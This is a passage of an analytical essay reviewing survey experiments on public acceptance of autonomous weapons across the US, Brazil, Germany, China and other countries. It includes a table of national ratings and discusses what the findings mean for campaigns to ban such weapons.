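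When the two drones carried the same risk of hitting civilians, about 86 percent of respondents still chose the human pilot. Their aversion cannot rest entirely on a belief that the machine makes more mistakes, unless many of them ignored or disbelieved what they had just read. In a further analysis of about 160 people from the control version of the larger survey, three beliefs predicted support for the autonomous drone: that it was less likely to misidentify civilians, that it was more likely to accomplish the mission, and that killing by a computer was more ethical than killing by a human. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the moral objection affects support separately from beliefs about accuracy and effectiveness. It appears to lead most people to choose the human pilot when the weapons are equally accurate, but not when that choice would mean more civilian deaths.

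Respondents also had to accept the risk figures as given. In a real war, the evidence that an autonomous weapon was safer would probably come from the army using it or the company selling it, and critics would dispute it. If people judge machine errors more harshly than human ones, one widely reported massacre could sway them more than a good average record. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) already describes a swarm of autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine, and a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July.

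The larger difficulty is that choosing a drone for one strike is not the same as opposing a ban. In the scenario, both weapons already existed, and respondents chose which one a UN-backed commander should use. Someone could reasonably pick the autonomous drone because it would kill fewer villagers and still want a treaty to keep such weapons away from dictators and terrorist groups. The researchers would have had to ask about a treaty as well to learn whether respondents opposed one. They did show that many people would accept an accurate autonomous weapon in a particular case, which would make a ban harder to defend but would not necessarily turn the public against it.

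Rosendorf and his colleagues do not think that their results make regulation pointless. The technology may never outperform human judgment, and some of the aversion seems to be non-contingent. They acknowledge that their questions may not have captured every aspect of dignity, that politicians and soldiers may think differently from the general public, and that they had surveyed only Americans. (They later found similar responses to information about risk in Brazil, Germany and China, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*)

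They advise campaigners to argue both that the weapons are prone to accidents and that automated killing is immoral. Warnings about accidents may win people over in the short run, but a campaign that relied on them alone would be vulnerable if the weapons improved. The survey answers suggest that the moral argument would be more persuasive if framed in terms of right and wrong rather than dignity, since most respondents saw no difference in dignity between the two drones.

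## The 2026 experiment in four countries, and how other surveys compare

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had so far tested only Americans, as had most other researchers. The United States has used armed drones against suspected militants for more than twenty years, and Americans may be unusually ready to judge a weapon by its results. Many of the experiments had also made the target a terrorist group, as in the Boko Haram scenario. Someone who would let a machine kill a member of Boko Haram might not let it kill a conscript in a foreign army. If many people feel that way, the earlier experiments overestimate public acceptance of autonomous weapons.

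The three and Anja Dahlmann, an arms control researcher, addressed both problems in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in February 2026 as *Mind over Metal*, according to IFSH.

### The experiment in four countries

The researchers varied what respondents read about the risk of misidentifying targets, and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data. This safeguard is useful in a four-country study because comparing enough groups of respondents will turn up some differences by chance.

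Information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague. The enemy's identity had no significant effect. Overall, Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than respondents in the other three countries did.

Respondents across the countries reacted similarly to risk, so the 2023 result is unlikely to be peculiar to Americans. The result for the enemy's identity also partly eases the concern that respondents had accepted a machine only because they thought so little of its victims. That result fits some earlier work on remote-controlled drones. Lushenko reports for Perry World House that when he and his co-authors varied the skin colour and location of the targets of American drone strikes, public support did not rise. But support was highest among respondents who were told none of these details, which suggests that knowing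 more about a target can still matter.

Like terrorists, the soldiers of an aggressive state are unsympathetic enemies, and respondents may have felt that these soldiers too had brought the attack on themselves. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about attitudes to a war in which the respondent's own country is the aggressor, or in which the enemy is a rebel movement with a just cause. A statistically insignificant result also cannot rule out a small effect.

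### A shared verdict or shared reasons

The experiment is better evidence that people in different countries all consider the risk of autonomous weapons hitting the wrong people than that they reach the same verdict on the weapons. Campaigners who appeal to a worldwide public conscience usually mean that people everywhere agree the weapons are unacceptable.

Evidence can shift opinion by a similar amount in two countries but produce a majority in only one of them, if they start from different levels of support. In a hypothetical case, 15 percent of people in one country and 35 percent in another would accept an autonomous weapon that is as risky as a human-operated one. If evidence of greater accuracy added 30 percentage points in both, acceptance would rise to 45 percent in the first country, short of a majority, and 65 percent in the second.

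A lawyer could still argue that a concern for civilians, shared by four such different societies, counts as public conscience under the Martens Clause. That may be right, but it would not help the case for a ban much, because people concerned mainly with civilian deaths would favour whichever weapon caused fewer of them. The campaign needs evidence that people in many countries also object in principle to the machine's role in killing.

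### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 1,000 people online in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". In a separate set of questions, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that using lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable.

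The table shows the average answers for three of the six uses and for the moral statement.

| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI suggests attack options | AI destroys enemy units by itself | "Morally unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 5.52 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 5.65 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 5.43 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 5.15 |
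| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 5.73 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.36 |

The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses in every country. This is the best evidence in any of these surveys of a reaction shared across countries, and it concerns the feature that campaigners object to. Even so, the system's average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. The middle is 4, though the article gives it as 3.5, apparently by mistake.

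The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Germans agreed quite strongly that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, yet on average they rated a system that fits the definition as slightly more appropriate than not. In Taiwan, both averages were above 5. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would push up the moral scores. The descriptions also differ. "Lethal autonomous weapon systems" sounds sinister, while the other question describes a *defence* system that destroys *enemy units* on a *battlefield* and doesn't mention civilians. Jungherr and his colleagues acknowledge that they described a defensive weapon, and expect people's principles to matter more if the weapon were offensive.

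The share of respondents answering "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. Because the averages include only people who gave ratings, they probably overstate acceptance somewhat.

### Why Chinese respondents are more supportive

Chinese respondents had the highest average support across the six uses, in line with their greater support in *Mind over Metal*. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, however, they were more opposed to autonomous weapons than Americans or Brazilians. Opinion may have changed since then, as drones became central to the war in Ukraine. The 2018 poll also opened by mentioning a UN review, which may have influenced answers more in some countries than in others. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise their armed forces in a survey,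 but that would not explain why a majority of them opposed the weapons in 2018.

The nine-country survey suggests another explanation. Of the nine publics, the Chinese were the most convinced that AI benefits society, the least worried about its risks and the most willing to use military force. When Jungherr and colleagues controlled for these attitudes and for age, gender and education, the variation between countries fell by about half. Some of China's greater support may therefore have little to do with beliefs about killing. People who think AI will improve the economy and help governments plan may be optimistic about AI weapons too.

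Comparisons of national averages are approximate because people in different countries may use the same seven-point scale differently. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI. The rest was among people within each country, so two Germans picked at random are likely to disagree far more than the average German and the average Chinese person do.

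### How much moral principle explains

To help explain the ratings, Jungherr and his colleagues measured principled opposition with three statements: that autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, that they violate fundamental ethical norms, and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Most people agreed with these statements. The average for the last one was above 6 in seven of the nine countries, and 5.5 in China.

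Yet people who agreed more strongly with this principle were hardly less favourable to military AI as a whole. The difference was mainly in how they rated the system that kills by itself. People whose principled opposition was one standard deviation above average (a typical distance from the average) rated that system 0.17 points lower on the seven-point scale, other things being equal. People who were one standard deviation above average in how beneficial they thought AI was rated it 0.74 points higher. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis of a single use, and a survey at one point in time cannot show cause and effect. Still, 0.17 points is a small difference for a principle that most respondents said they held.

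The nine-country survey measured opposition in principle, but not opposition that depends on how well the weapons work. Horowitz and Sarah Maxey drew that distinction in *Morally opposed?* (2026). As Jungherr and his colleagues summarise it, some opponents have a moral conviction that humans should make life-or-death decisions, while others object because of the outcomes they expect. This is close to Rosendorf's distinction between non-contingent and contingent objections. *Mind over Metal*, the other large study of 2026, varied the expected outcome, so the two studies complement each other.

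Neither study shows how many people would stick to the principle if it meant more deaths. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), an experiment on other weapons, gives some idea of what a firmer aversion looks like. It presented 1,046 American adults with military strikes, randomly and independently varying the weapon, its effectiveness and the expected number of civilian casualties to estimate the effect of each. Civilian casualties mattered most, but the type of weapon mattered even when the casualties were the same. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, finally, nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon even when it was less effective or would kill more people.

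In the 2023 experiment on autonomous drones, by contrast, most Americans gave up their preference for the human pilot once choosing the pilot put civilians at slightly greater risk. This suggests that the aversion to autonomous weapons is weaker than the aversion to chemical or nuclear ones, although the comparison is loose because Allison and colleagues used a different design and did not include autonomous weapons. A campaigner could reply that a century of horror and near-universal treaties made chemical weapons repugnant, and that a ban might in time do the same for autonomous weapons. But such an aversion can evidently form without a ban, since Americans were most averse to nuclear weapons, which their country has never agreed to ban.

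### How the question changes the answer

The results of recent American polls vary widely. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, in which 48 percent of Americans opposed their country developing autonomous weapons and 39 percent supported it. Support rose to 53 percent when the pollsters asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first.

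Other researchers have found the same effect of competition. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes an American experiment from 2015 in which support also rose when other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. Jungherr and his colleagues cite *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a study of 2,500 Americans, as linking perceived competition to greater support. Competition may also help explain an odd result in the nine-country survey, where people who thought AI was more dangerous were slightly more favourable to its military use. They may have concluded that their own army could not do without it.

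These findings are compatible with *Mind over Metal*, where the enemy's identity made no difference. *Mind over Metal* varied whom the weapon would be used against, while Gallup varied whether a rival would have it too. Someone could want every country to give up autonomous weapons and still want their own country to have them if the others won't, so the 53 percent may include many people who would support a treaty.

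Questions about human control produce the largest majorities. In *New Poll*, a survey for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco reported that 75 percent of Americans wanted decisions about lethal force to involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. The wording does not specify when a human must exercise that judgment. A respondent could therefore agree with it and still choose the autonomous drone in Rosendorf's scenario, where a human commander decides whether to launch the strike but not exactly whom it hits.

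In the same poll, two thirds of respondents said the military should adopt safeguards against the use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026). But someone worried only about surveillance would also have had good reason to say yes. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) has a similar problem. In that survey, conducted during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, 53 percent said that companies should have the right to keep their AI out of applications such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is a view about companies' rights as much as about the weapons.

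Experiments avoid some of these problems, but researchers still decide what to vary. Carpenter gave an example in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. One team had found Americans somewhat more willing to use nuclear weapons under favourable conditions. When another team repeated the study and added information about harm to enemy civilians, willingness depended greatly on how many civilians would suffer. Rosendorf and his colleagues have included the danger to civilians from the start, and have now added the type of enemy. They have not yet published an experiment that varies whether rival states have killer robots or whether a treaty forbids them.
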